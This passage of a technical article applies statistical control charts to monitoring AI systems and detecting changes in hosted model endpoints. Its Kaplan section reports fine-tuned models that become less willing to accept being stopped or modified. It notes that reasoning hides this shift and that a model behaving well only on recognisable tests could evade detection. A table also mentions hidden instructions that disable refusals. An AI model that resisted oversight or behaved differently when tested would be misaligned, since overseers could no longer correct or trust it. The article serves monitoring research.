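Leaving unexplained curves in the baseline can also distort the control limits, although medians reduce the effect of one very bad day. The operator can check for this by calculating the limits with and without them. If the two sets of limits differ a lot, the operator needs more data.

Missing and unusual answers need their own rules. Tschisgale and Wulff lost nine of their 702 measurement times to a technical fault and filled the gaps with the overall mean, which made little difference in such a long series. Filling three gaps this way in a 30-day baseline would make the standard deviation about 5% too small, so it is better to leave them empty. Nicholson excluded both refusals and connection errors, but a control chart should count refusals as failed answers, because a system that starts refusing ordinary questions has changed. Timeouts are less clear-cut, so the operator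 could count them on a separate chart.

Once the baseline is clean, the operator should set the limits from curves that were not used to estimate the reference curve or the spread, as Centofanti did with the ferry voyages. Using the same curves for both steps can make the limits far too low, even with only ten points per curve. Suppose an operator estimates the means, variances and correlations at all ten context lengths from 30 curves and keeps all ten principal components in T². If the data are normal, T² averages 9.7 on those 30 curves but 16.6 on new in-control ones, so limits taken from the 30 curves would cause frequent false alarms. An operator with too few curves to split can leave out one curve at a time and score it against estimates from the rest.

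### The actual ARL0 of a chart with an estimated baseline

Even a clean baseline gives only estimates, so a chart designed for one false alarm every 370 days may raise them far more often. The table shows this for a three-sigma chart of independent, normally distributed daily scores, assuming the centre is exact and only the standard deviation estimate is wrong.

| Days in baseline | ARL0 if the estimate is one standard error too low | ARL0 if it is one standard error too high |
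|---|---|---|
| 30 | 109 | about 1,450 |
| 100 | 188 | about 760 |
| 1,000 | 298 | about 460 |

About one operator in six gets an estimate lower than the one in the first of these cases. The error does not average out over time, because the same limits apply every day until the operator re-estimates them.

Charts that accumulate evidence are also sensitive to small errors in the centre. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, illustrate this with a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. If X is the latest value, in units of its standard deviation, and m is the estimated usual mean, the charted sum follows

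S(new) = max(0, S(old) + X − m − 0.5).

The chart raises an alarm when S reaches 2.84, which gives an ARL0 of 100 if m is exactly right. If m is slightly too low, every step adds a little too much to S. A standard approximation gives an ARL0 of about 54 if m comes from 50 baseline observations and is one standard error too low. With 1,000 observations it is about 86, and Gandy and Kvaløy describe the effect as still substantial at that size. They also simulated charts that estimated both m and the standard deviation from 50 baseline observations. Only about half reached the intended ARL0 of 100, and more than a fifth had one below 50.

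The same problem affects the EWMA of the curve's mean, recommended earlier for slow declines. With 30 baseline days, the estimated centre has a standard error of 0.18 daily standard deviations. When λ = 0.2, this equals 0.55 standard deviations of the EWMA, so a limit set at three standard deviations can easily be less than 2.5 from the true centre on one side. An EWMA therefore needs a more precise estimate of the centre than a chart that judges each curve alone.

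Published ARL0 figures can hide differences between charts if they average over many possible baselines. Two charts with ARL0s of 50 and 690 average 370, but the operator who has the first one gets a false alarm every 50 days. Gandy and Kvaløy found that correcting the limit to bring the average to its target makes short ARL0s more common, because a few charts with very long run lengths pull the average up and the correction therefore lowers the limit. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, recommend that anyone who promises a false-alarm rate state whether it is an average over baselines or holds for the particular chart in use.

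Gandy and Kvaløy's own correction aims at the particular chart. It uses the bootstrap to find out how wrong a baseline of the given size tends to be:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the baseline, and find the limit that would give the target ARL0 if the baseline represented normal behaviour exactly.
2. Draw a sample of the same size from the baseline, with replacement, and re-estimate the mean and standard deviation from it.
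3. Calculate two limits for a chart that uses these new estimates: the one that seems right judging by the resample, and the one that actually gives the target ARL0 on the original baseline. The gap between them is the error from trusting a sample of this size.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and raise the first limit by enough to cover the gap in 90% of cases.

In simulations, about 90% of the corrected charts reached an ARL0 of at least 100, and the correction only slightly slowed the detection of real changes. The calculation works better with the logarithm of the limit, particularly for small baselines. Resampling the data also kept the false-alarm rate close to its target when the data were skewed, while sampling from a fitted normal distribution did not.

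For an AI chart, the operator should resample whole daily curves, because resampling single answers would lose the variation between days. This also assumes that the days are independent. The method is less suitable for T1 and other charts that judge each curve alone, because their limits depend on rare extreme values that a small baseline may not contain. For such charts, Gandy and Kvaløy advise against simple resampling when the sample is small. They suggest drawing from a fitted distribution instead, which reintroduces an assumption about the noise.

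The required baseline size depends on the chart and on whether the operator makes such a correction. Jiang and Yang report recommendations of at least 300 observations for an uncorrected chart of single values and about 40 for a corrected one. Both figures apply to particular charts and accuracy targets, and Jiang and Yang conclude that no universal minimum exists.

### Conformal limits and the 199-curve minimum

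Conformal prediction, a method from machine learning, avoids assumptions about the noise distribution by using only the ranks of the scores. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, applies it to control charts. The operator first estimates the reference curve and the spread from one set of Phase I curves. A separate set of n baseline curves then provides the limits. The operator calculates a score, such as T1, for each of these and for the new curve. The conformal p-value is

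p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

The chart raises an alarm if p is at most the chosen false-alarm rate α. Suppose three of 199 baseline scores are at least as high as today's. Then p = 4/200 = 0.02, and a chart with α = 0.005 does not raise an alarm. If today's score is higher than all 199, p = 1/200 = 0.005 and the chart raises an alarm. If nothing has changed, today's score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 0.005. Ties between scores, which are common with success counts, can only lower that probability.

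The 1s in the formula keep the p-value above zero. Burger describes the p-value as the proportion of baseline scores at least as high as the new one, which is zero whenever the new curve scores higher than every baseline curve. With 30 baseline curves, this happens by chance about once every 31 days, so the chart would raise false alarms at least that often however low the operator set α. Burger's formula for the control limit avoids this mistake by using the baseline score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), counted from the lowest and rounded up.

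Because p cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), a false-alarm rate of 0.005 needs at least 199 baseline curves. At one curve a day, that takes more than six months, not counting the time to collect the curves that estimate the reference. The ten-length probe set would use about 5.1 billion input tokens over those 199 days. The three-sigma rate of 0.0027 needs at least 370 curves. If two charts split an overall rate of 0.005 equally, each needs at least 399 scores, but both sets of scores can come from the same curves.

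Collecting four curves a day would fill the baseline in 50 days, but it has drawbacks. If the operator keeps measuring four times a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per curve means a false alarm every 50 days instead of every 200. Returning to one curve a day restores the 200-day interval, but the baseline still covers only 50 days of conditions. Curves from the same day also resemble one another, so the baseline's 199 curves are not independent examples.

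The conformal guarantee is an average over possible baselines, so it does not guarantee the false-alarm rate of any particular chart. With the limit at the highest of 199 independent scores, half of all operators would get an ARL0 below about 290, and 14% would get one below 100. To be 90% sure that a chart's actual false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.005, an operator would need 460 baseline curves, or about 15 months of daily measurements.

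The method requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the baseline curves and the new curve is equally probable, but it does not require a particular noise distribution. Burger describes exchangeability as a formal version of a stable, in-control process. A gradual trend breaks it because later curves tend to score higher or lower than earlier ones. A change of grader or hardware also breaks it, as does a weekly cycle if the baseline contains only weekdays. If one day's conditions carry over to the next, false alarms can come in clusters even when their average rate is right. EWMA values are not exchangeable because each contains most of the previous one, so conformal limits suit charts such as T1 better than they suit running averages.

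Selective cleaning also breaks exchangeability. If an operator collects 201 baseline scores and deletes the two highest because they look odd, the score of a new in-control curve exceeds all 199 remaining scores with probability 3/202, or almost 1.5%, which is three times the intended rate.

An operator who cannot wait six months can accept more false alarms at first. With 60 baseline curves, the lowest possible conformal rate is 1/61, or about one false alarm every two months, which may be tolerable if checking an alarm takes only an hour. Alternatively, the operator can calculate limits from a fitted distribution with the bootstrap correction and replace them with conformal limits later. Some systems will change before the baseline is long enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and reported suspected changes on 29.

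## Separating changes in the inputs from changes in the system

Changes in users' questions do not affect a baseline from a fixed probe set. An operator can also chart the system's answers to real users, but those results can change when users ask different questions, even if the system stays the same.

### Probe sets and live traffic

The main weakness of a probe set is that users may ask about things it doesn't cover. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, which concerns a Microsoft assistant that creates and edits documents. Privacy rules prevent the developers from reading users' prompts, so they cannot directly check whether their test questions resemble real ones. If a test set contains too many requests of a kind the assistant handles well, the assistant's overall score will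 be too high.

Levit and colleagues therefore describe each interaction by 21 properties. A language model inside the protected system labels some, such as the user's intent, and ordinary software records others, such as the length of the query. They then compare how often each value of a property occurs in live traffic and in the test set. The alignment score is 1 if the frequencies match and 0 if the test set is no closer to live traffic than a random reshuffling of its frequencies would be. An operator could use this score to check monthly whether a probe set still resembles real use. However, the score covers only the inputs, and an update to the labelling model could look like a change in what users want.

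Levit and colleagues generate new test data every week so that the data stays representative as users change. But a control chart that used new questions every week would lose the advantage of fixed ones.

Scores on a fixed probe set can also rise because the provider stored the prompts and trained later versions of the model on them, even if the model is no better at new questions. To check for this, the operator can write a second, reserve set of questions at the start and use it only a few times a year. If scores rise on the daily set but not on the reserve set, training on the daily questions is a likely explanation. When the mean score on each set has a standard deviation of 0.0126, as in the ten-length example, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of 0.018. A gain of 0.05 from such training would therefore move the difference by 2.8 standard deviations.

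Live traffic avoids both problems but has no known correct answers to check outputs against. Users' ratings are a partial substitute. Levit and colleagues had about 5,300 rated interactions for document creation, and 70.5% of the ratings were positive. However, users who rate answers may differ from those who don't.

### When harder questions lower the success rate

Suppose a system answers 4,000 user prompts a day, which people have sorted into three grades of difficulty. Each cell for a grade gives the grade's share of the day's prompts and the system's success rate on it.

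| Day | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60%, 0.95 | 30%, 0.80 | 10%, 0.50 | 0.86 |
| More hard prompts | 30%, 0.95 | 30%, 0.80 | 40%, 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Fault and fewer hard prompts | 80%, 0.90 | 15%, 0.75 | 5%, 0.45 | 0.855 |

On the day with more hard prompts, the overall success rate falls by about 25 standard deviations, so a chart of that rate is certain to raise an alarm. But the system performs as well as before at every difficulty grade, so a chart of the success rate against difficulty has the same three points as usual and gives no reason for an alarm.

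The last row shows the opposite error. The system has become worse at every grade, but the prompts are easier, so the overall rate falls by less than one standard deviation. The curve, however, is 0.05 too low at all three points.

An operator who wants a single number can weight the three success rates by their usual shares instead of the day's shares. This gives 0.86 on the day with more hard prompts and 0.81 on the day with the fault.

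The control limits still have to allow for the number of prompts at each grade. When the number of easy prompts falls from 2,400 to 1,200, the standard deviation of their success rate rises from 0.0044 to 0.0063. Three-sigma limits set for 2,400 prompts would then give a false alarm at that grade about once every 30 days instead of once every 370.

The difficulty grades must not depend on how well the system performs. If the operator graded a prompt as hard whenever the system failed on it, a decline in performance would move prompts into the hard grade and might leave the curve unchanged.

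Even a sound difficulty scale cannot account for a property of the inputs that nobody has measured. Suppose half of the hard prompts are in English, where the system succeeds on 60%, and half are in other languages, where it succeeds on 40%. If the share in other languages rises to 90%, the success rate on hard prompts falls from 50% to 42%. With 400 hard prompts a day, that is a drop of 3.2 standard deviations, enough to trigger an alarm even though the system has not changed.

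### Predicting the curve from the inputs

An operator who records the language of each prompt can predict the fall. When a share x of the hard prompts is in other languages, the expected success rate is 0.60 − 0.20x, which is 0.42 when x is 0.9. The operator can then chart the residual, the difference between the observed and expected rates. This is called a regression control chart, and quality engineers have used it since the 1960s.

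Centofanti, Lepore and colleagues (2020), in *Functional Regression Control Chart*, extend the idea to curves. They use Phase I data to learn how a response curve Y depends on covariates, which are measured conditions that influence it. The covariates can be curves too. After centring and scaling all the curves, the model is

Y(t) = Σₖ ∫ Xₖ(s) βₖ(s, t) ds + noise,

where βₖ(s, t) is the effect of covariate k at point s on the response at point t. The calculation has four steps:

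1. Find the principal components of the covariates and of the response.
2. Use least squares to predict the response's scores from the covariates' scores.
3. Subtract the predicted curve from the observed one to obtain the residual curve.
4. Chart T² and SPE for the residual curve.

With ten context lengths, each covariate curve would have 100 coefficients before the reduction to principal components. Centofanti mentions a simpler version in which the response at each point depends only on the covariates at the same point. For live traffic, the success rate at 16,000 tokens would then depend only on the mix of prompts of that length, and each covariate would need ten coefficients instead of 100.

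Predictions are less certain when the covariates are unusual. Suppose the baseline covers 50 days on which the share of hard prompts in other languages averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the daily noise in the success rate has a standard deviation of 0.025. The estimated slope then has a standard error of 0.07, which matters little on ordinary days. But at a share of 90%, the predicted rate has a standard error of almost 0.03, so the residual has a total standard deviation of 0.038. Three-sigma limits based only on the daily noise would raise a false alarm on almost 5% of such days.

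Centofanti and colleagues therefore propose a studentized residual,

e(t) = (Y(t) − Ŷ(t)) / √(v(t) + w(t)),

where Ŷ is the predicted curve and v is the variance of the noise. The term w is the variance of the prediction, which grows as the covariates move away from their usual values. On the day with 90% of hard prompts in other languages, a residual of 0.08 is 3.2 standard deviations without this correction and 2.1 with it. The correction also makes real faults harder to detect on unusual days.

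Their simulations show that this problem can persist with a large baseline. They used 1,000 curves to fit the model and 3,000 more to set control limits for an average of 100 curves between false alarms (ARL0). When all three covariates shifted and the response did not otherwise change, false alarms came every 63 curves on average. A shift in the first covariate alone reduced the interval to 78, while shifts in either of the others had no clear effect. The first covariate's estimated coefficients had roughly nine times as much error as the others'. Keeping more principal components largely solved the problem with this baseline. With baselines of 50 or 100 curves, using studentized residuals kept the false-alarm rate closer to its target.

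When only the response changed, the regression chart took 8 curves on average to detect a small constant shift, compared with 62 for a chart that ignored the covariates. But the covariates explained 97% of the variation in the response, so removing their effect cut its standard deviation to about a sixth. If the measured inputs explained 30% of the variation in an AI system's success rate, the standard deviation would fall by only 16%.

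Centofanti and colleagues also tested the chart on a ferry whose owner had coated the hull to save fuel. The baseline was the 112 voyages before the coating, and another 203 voyages came after it. The response was cumulative fuel consumption over each voyage, and the covariates were sailing time, speed and two components of the wind. After the coating, the regression chart raised an alarm about every second voyage, with or without studentized residuals. Charts that ignored the covariates raised one every 9 to 11 voyages. The coating had reduced fuel consumption, so these alarms indicated an improvement.

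The residual curve can also show where a change occurred. *funcharts* (2022), a paper on the R package, gives another shipping example, in which emissions in the middle of one voyage were unusually low for the conditions.

An operator should choose covariates that the system cannot affect. Prompt length and language are suitable, but answer length is not. If a faulty update made the answers short and wrong, a regression on answer length might predict the low success rate and leave a residual close to zero.

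A single regression may also be too simple. Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Mixture Regression Control Chart*, studied welding in car manufacturing, where the response can relate to the covariates in several different ways during normal operation. Their chart fits several regressions together and raises an alarm when a curve is improbable under the mixture. An AI system's outputs could also relate to its inputs in several ways if the provider sent some prompts to a small model and others to a large one.

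### Comparing single answers with one fitted model

Live prompts arrive one at a time, and a day may bring too few of some kinds to fit a reliable curve. In *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020) instead compare each new observation with a model fitted to past data. Their chart aims to detect concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, but not covariate drift, a change in the inputs alone.

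For a language model, the fitted model can be a small logistic regression that uses measured features of the prompt to predict whether the answer will be correct, so the operator does not need access to the language model's weights.

Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the predicted chance of a right answer. The chart uses the score vector, which is the gradient of the log-likelihood. It shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the log-probability of the observed result. For a logistic regression with one feature x, the two components are

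y − p and (y − p)x.

While the relation holds, y equals p on average for every kind of prompt, so both components average zero regardless of the mix of prompts. Suppose x is 0 for easy prompts and 1 for hard ones.

| Situation | Success on easy prompts | Success on hard prompts | Share of hard prompts | Overall success | Average of y − p | Average of (y − p)x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
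| More hard prompts | 0.90 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Better on hard, worse on easy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |

A chart of the overall success rate would give a false alarm in the second row and miss the real change in the third. The averages of the score components avoid both errors.

Zhang and colleagues apply an EWMA to the score vector and combine its components into a T² statistic, which accounts for their spreads and correlations. They acknowledge that a change in the inputs can still cause false alarms, because it can alter the spread of the scores without moving their average. In the example, when 80% of the prompts are hard, the variance of (y − p)x is 60% higher, so the three-sigma limits are at only 2.4 of the actual standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues recommend charting the components separately as well as together. A change in the average moves a component's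 EWMA to one side, while a change in spread makes it swing more widely in both directions.

This protection against input changes also depends on the fitted model. A model that left out difficulty and predicted 0.75 for every prompt would have an average score of zero at baseline, but −0.09 with 80% hard prompts. A change in an unmeasured input can therefore distort this chart, as it did the curve against difficulty.

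Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 196,587 credit card customers from 2003 to 2008. They used data from 2003 to 2005 to fit models that predicted default and data from 2006 to set the control limits, then monitored the period from January 2007 to August 2008. The score chart signalled consistently from about March 2007, but a chart of classification errors did so only from about January 2008. A chart of the model's intercept, corrected for correlations between the parameters, showed that applicants with the same characteristics had become more likely to default. This one historical case shows that the relation between applicants' characteristics and default can change long before the error rate clearly does.

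Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, distinguish concept drift charts from profile charts. Profile monitoring groups the data into batches, fits a curve to each batch and looks for changes between the curves. Drift monitoring compares a stream of single observations with one model and fits nothing to the new data. The distinction is less sharp for charts such as T1, which compare a new curve's raw readings directly with a reference curve, but it is still useful when choosing a chart. A daily probe set supplies complete batches with the same design, so it suits a profile chart, while irregular live traffic suits a drift chart.

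Wu and Apley keep the statistic of Zhang and colleagues but set its limits by bootstrapping. In one simulation, they fitted a line to 2,000 observations and then monitored new data. Starting at observation 201 of the new data, half of the observations came from a different line, and in a typical run the chart raised an alarm at observation 258. With no change, the false-alarm rate stayed near its target of 0.001 per observation, compared with above 0.06 under the original limits. Even the target rate is high for a busy system. With 4,000 graded prompts a day, an average of four values a day would fall beyond the limit, although they would tend to cluster because successive EWMA values are similar.

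The method requires a model whose likelihood has a gradient, so it does not apply directly to random forests. The number of parameters is also a problem with large neural networks. In their neural-network example, Wu and Apley monitored only the 33 parameters of the last layer, out of a few thousand.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs without correct answers

All these charts of success need graded answers. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) avoids grading by charting the embedding that a network computes from each input before its final output. An embedding far from those of familiar inputs suggests that the input is unusual.

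The chart uses data depth, a measure of how central an embedding is among a set of reference embeddings. One version is halfspace depth. If each embedding has only two numbers, its halfspace depth is the smallest share of reference points on either side of any line through it. This depth is near one half in the middle of a symmetrical cloud of reference points and zero outside the cloud. The chart plots r, the share of reference points that are no deeper than the new point, and raises an alarm if r is at most the chosen false-alarm rate.

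Malinovskaya and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts images into ten classes, such as cats and ships, with about 90% accuracy. Each embedding had 16 numbers. The reference set for each class contained the training images that the network had classified most confidently. The test used 10,000 ordinary images and 400 from four new classes: kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets. The chart compared each image with the reference set for its predicted class, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The results below are for one of the versions they recommend.

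| Reference images per class | Alarms on ordinary images | Alarms on images from new classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47% | 91% |
| 3,000 | 39% | 86% |
| 4,000 | 31% | 79% |

These false-alarm rates are six to nine times the intended rate. If 1% of images came from new classes, only about one alarm in 40 would be for one of those images, even with the largest reference set. The network's mistakes explain part of the excess. Averaged over the versions and reference sizes, the charts flagged about 92% of the misclassified images, which an operator might well want to check. But with 4,000 reference images, the chart also flagged about 25% of the correctly classified ones.

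The choice of reference images probably explains much of the rest. Confidently classified training images are more alike than ordinary new images, which makes many ordinary images look extreme by comparison. A reference set of ordinary images that the network had not trained on should bring the false-alarm rate closer to 5%, though the chart might miss more of the new classes.

The chart could still help track the share of unusual inputs. Suppose it usually flags 31% of 4,000 daily inputs, and one day a tenth of the inputs are a new kind that it flags 79% of the time. The share flagged then rises to about 36%, which is more than six standard deviations above normal if the inputs are independent.

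This chart can raise an alarm when the system's answers have not become worse, because a network may handle an unfamiliar input well. It can also miss a failure on familiar inputs, because a question keeps the same embedding even when its correct answer changes.

If the embeddings come from the monitored system, an update to it can move them and cause an alarm even when users ask the same questions. For a language model, the operator can instead compute embeddings of the prompts with a separate, fixed model. An update to the monitored system then cannot move the embedding of a given prompt, although it may still change what users ask.

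## Testing the chart with known changes to a model

The baseline determines how often a chart raises false alarms, but it does not show which changes the chart would detect. Wei and colleagues used simulated faults to test their chart for wood boards. An operator of an AI system can deliberately change a copy of the model and see whether the chart raises an alarm.

The operator first measures the unchanged model repeatedly, treats some measurements as new and compares them with the rest. The share of these new measurements that raise an alarm is the actual false-alarm rate. The operator then changes the model by a small, known amount, measures it again, and repeats this with larger changes. For each change, the operator records the share of curves that raise an alarm, the average number of curves until the first alarm and the cost of the queries.

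Anyone who has the weights can delete some of them, store them at lower precision (quantization) or train the model further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning). Users of a hosted endpoint can't do this, but they can imitate some faults, for example by cutting the middle out of long inputs, changing the temperature or sending the probe set to an older version of the model.

### Rising shares of harmful advice

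Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no separate reasoning phase. Both models answered three batteries of questions:

- **Self-interest:** 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model declines resources or access that its task does not need.
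- **Oversight:** 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified.
- **Harmful requests:** 35 requests from a public benchmark, which the model should refuse.

A separate language model labelled the answers, and the score on each battery was the percentage of answers that it labelled as aligned.

To create known changes, Kaplan fine-tuned versions of the models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between 0 and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan compared each version with the 0% version instead of the original model, which separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

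In the null test, each of 40 combinations of model version and settings answered the self-interest battery twice. The two scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, the number expected at a 5% error rate. But 40 comparisons are only a rough check, because a true error rate of 10% would produce two or fewer such cases about 22% of the time. To check a chart's false-alarm rate of 0.005, an operator would need about 2,000 comparisons to expect ten false alarms.

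Kaplan defines the smallest detectable shift as the shift that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80%). On self-interest, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. Qwen with reasoning on gave aligned answers about 95% of the time, which left little room for random variation. The harmful-request battery had only 35 questions and no rewordings, so its smallest detectable shifts were larger, at 11 to 23 points.

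Shifts would have to be larger for a daily chart to detect them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.005, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.81, which makes every smallest detectable shift 30% larger. Improving the grader would barely help, because labelling errors caused only 2 to 16% of the variability. Adding questions would help, but halving the smallest detectable shift would take four times as many.

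Kaplan also found that a single overall score can miss a real change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Qwen's overall score fell by 2.6 points after training on harmful answers only, which was within the noise. But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16. If all seven scores had equal weight and the other five had not moved, the overall score would have fallen by 34/7, or about 4.9 points, which the run was too small to detect reliably. The average over ten context lengths hides a fault at one length in the same way.

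The two falls were probably overestimates, because Kaplan chose them as the clearest of seven in a small run. On new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points and oversight by less than three. The dilution is arithmetic, however, so it would affect smaller falls too. An operator could apply T1 to the seven scores, because without smoothing their order does not matter.

### Reasoning can hide the change

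With reasoning on, Qwen's answers to the self-interest questions barely changed until 90% of its training answers were harmful. Kaplan then retested the same fine-tuned versions with reasoning off. The table shows the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, relative to the 0% version.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
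| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

A probe set run only with reasoning on would have missed a 30-point shift. The 75% version showed the same pattern on new medical questions, giving harmful answers to 2% of them with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

Kaplan also limited the reasoning to a fixed number of tokens. These results can be read as a response curve because the limits can be ordered by size. The scores below for the 75% version are the 0% version's scores minus the measured shift.

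| Limit on reasoning (tokens) | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned on self-interest, 0% version | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Aligned on self-interest, 75% version | 63.5% | 89.2% | 93.0% | 92.3% |

Most of the change is at the left end of the curve, so a profile chart could show that the model had changed mainly when it answered directly. Kaplan did not chart this curve over time, but an operator could with T1.

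It is uncertain why reasoning hides the shift. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer occurred in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model isn't simply reasoning its way to a bad answer and then concealing it. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the shift in the 75% version was 15 points, compared with 23 with no reasoning and 5 with 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning. Part of the effect may therefore come from having any text before the answer, although the evidence for this is weaker. The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning also raised the 0% version's score to nearly 97%, which leaves less room for differences between versions to show.

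These results come from two models with at most nine billion parameters, and most versions had only one training run. Two AI judges also rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. Questions that looked more like tests did not show smaller shifts, but a model that deliberately behaved well on tests could avoid detection by any probe set it recognised.

### Comparing the text of the answers

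Kaplan's method needs somebody to decide which answers are good. Other researchers ask only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from an endpoint. They measure the similarity of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is

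average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

If the same model wrote both sets, answers are as similar between sets as within them, so the distance is about zero. The tester can run a two-sample test by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recalculating the distance each time, which shows how large it gets by chance.

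Gao and colleagues asked five open models to continue each of 25 short Wikipedia passages ten times, in up to 50 tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantized and watermarked versions with a median probability of 77%. If the distance is roughly normally distributed and a change shifts it without altering its spread, that corresponds to about 43% at the 0.5% rate used for a daily chart. The test also detected Llama-3 8B more than half of the time after one pass of fine-tuning on computer code, even though the Wikipedia passages were unrelated to code.

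They then tested 31 commercial endpoints offering Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same approach to an AI agent's choice of tools. Its similarity is 1 if the agent picks the same tool for the same kind of request and 0 otherwise, so the distance depends only on how often the agent picks each tool.

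In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) collect one answer per prompt from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model. They score each answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks in the local copy's list of possible next tokens, so less probable tokens give a higher score. If the endpoint runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores, which is also the idea behind conformal limits. Over many prompts, the endpoint's ranks among the local scores should then be evenly spread, and the test measures how far they are from that.

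Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with 100 endpoint queries each. They imagined a provider that sends a share of its queries to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over shares from 0 to 100%. The false-alarm rate was nominally 5%.

| Planted change | Rank-based test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B with 4-bit weights | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B with 4-bit weights | 0.59 | 0.50 |
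| Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| The same three models with 8-bit weights | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden instructions that disable refusals (two models) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank-based test was usually better, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights. Both tests made the same number of queries to the endpoint, but the rank-based test also used 10,000 answers from the local copy. Because it needs a local copy, the rank-based test cannot be used on models whose weights are not public.

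These tests make one comparison at a time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accumulates evidence over time, as an EWMA does. Each fingerprint consists of the answers to 800 short requests, converted to embeddings. The system compares every new fingerprint with a baseline and raises an alarm when the combined evidence is strong enough.

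Leshin and colleagues made five kinds of change to a model they hosted and took a fingerprint of it every hour. The system detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, and quantization at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. These results are useful evidence on detection delay, but Leshin and colleagues do not report an ARL0, so readers cannot tell how much of the speed comes from a low alarm threshold.

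### Prompts with two nearly tied first tokens

At very low temperatures, a model almost always gives the same first token, so its answers usually reveal little about a small change. The exception is a prompt for which two tokens are almost tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these prompts border inputs and base their B3IT method on them.

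Before the software picks a token, the model gives each candidate a score. If the two highest scores differ by g, and all others are much lower, the probability of the leading token at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

Suppose a small change in the weights moves g from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, which would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 0.99995, so a handful of answers is enough. If g had started at 1, p at that temperature would have been practically 1 both before and after the change, and the answers would not have revealed it.

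Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two tokens, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of a small change is

p(1 − p) × (c/T)²,

where c is the rate at which the change moves g. With an exact tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero. Exact ties would almost never occur if computers used infinitely precise numbers, but rounding and variation in server load make them common enough to use.

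To find border inputs, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first output token varies. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline. Every later test uses five prompts with three answers each, or 15 queries.

In the simplest version of B3IT, any token that appears in only one of the two samples raises an alarm. If two tokens are equally probable, three answers to a prompt all agree by chance a quarter of the time, so at least one of the five prompts would cause a false alarm in 76% of tests. If the operator raised an alarm only when all five prompts gave three identical answers, the ARL0 would be 4⁵, or 1,024 tests, but the chart would miss changes that broke only some of the ties. Chauvin and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by averaging the difference between the old and new token frequencies over the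 five prompts.

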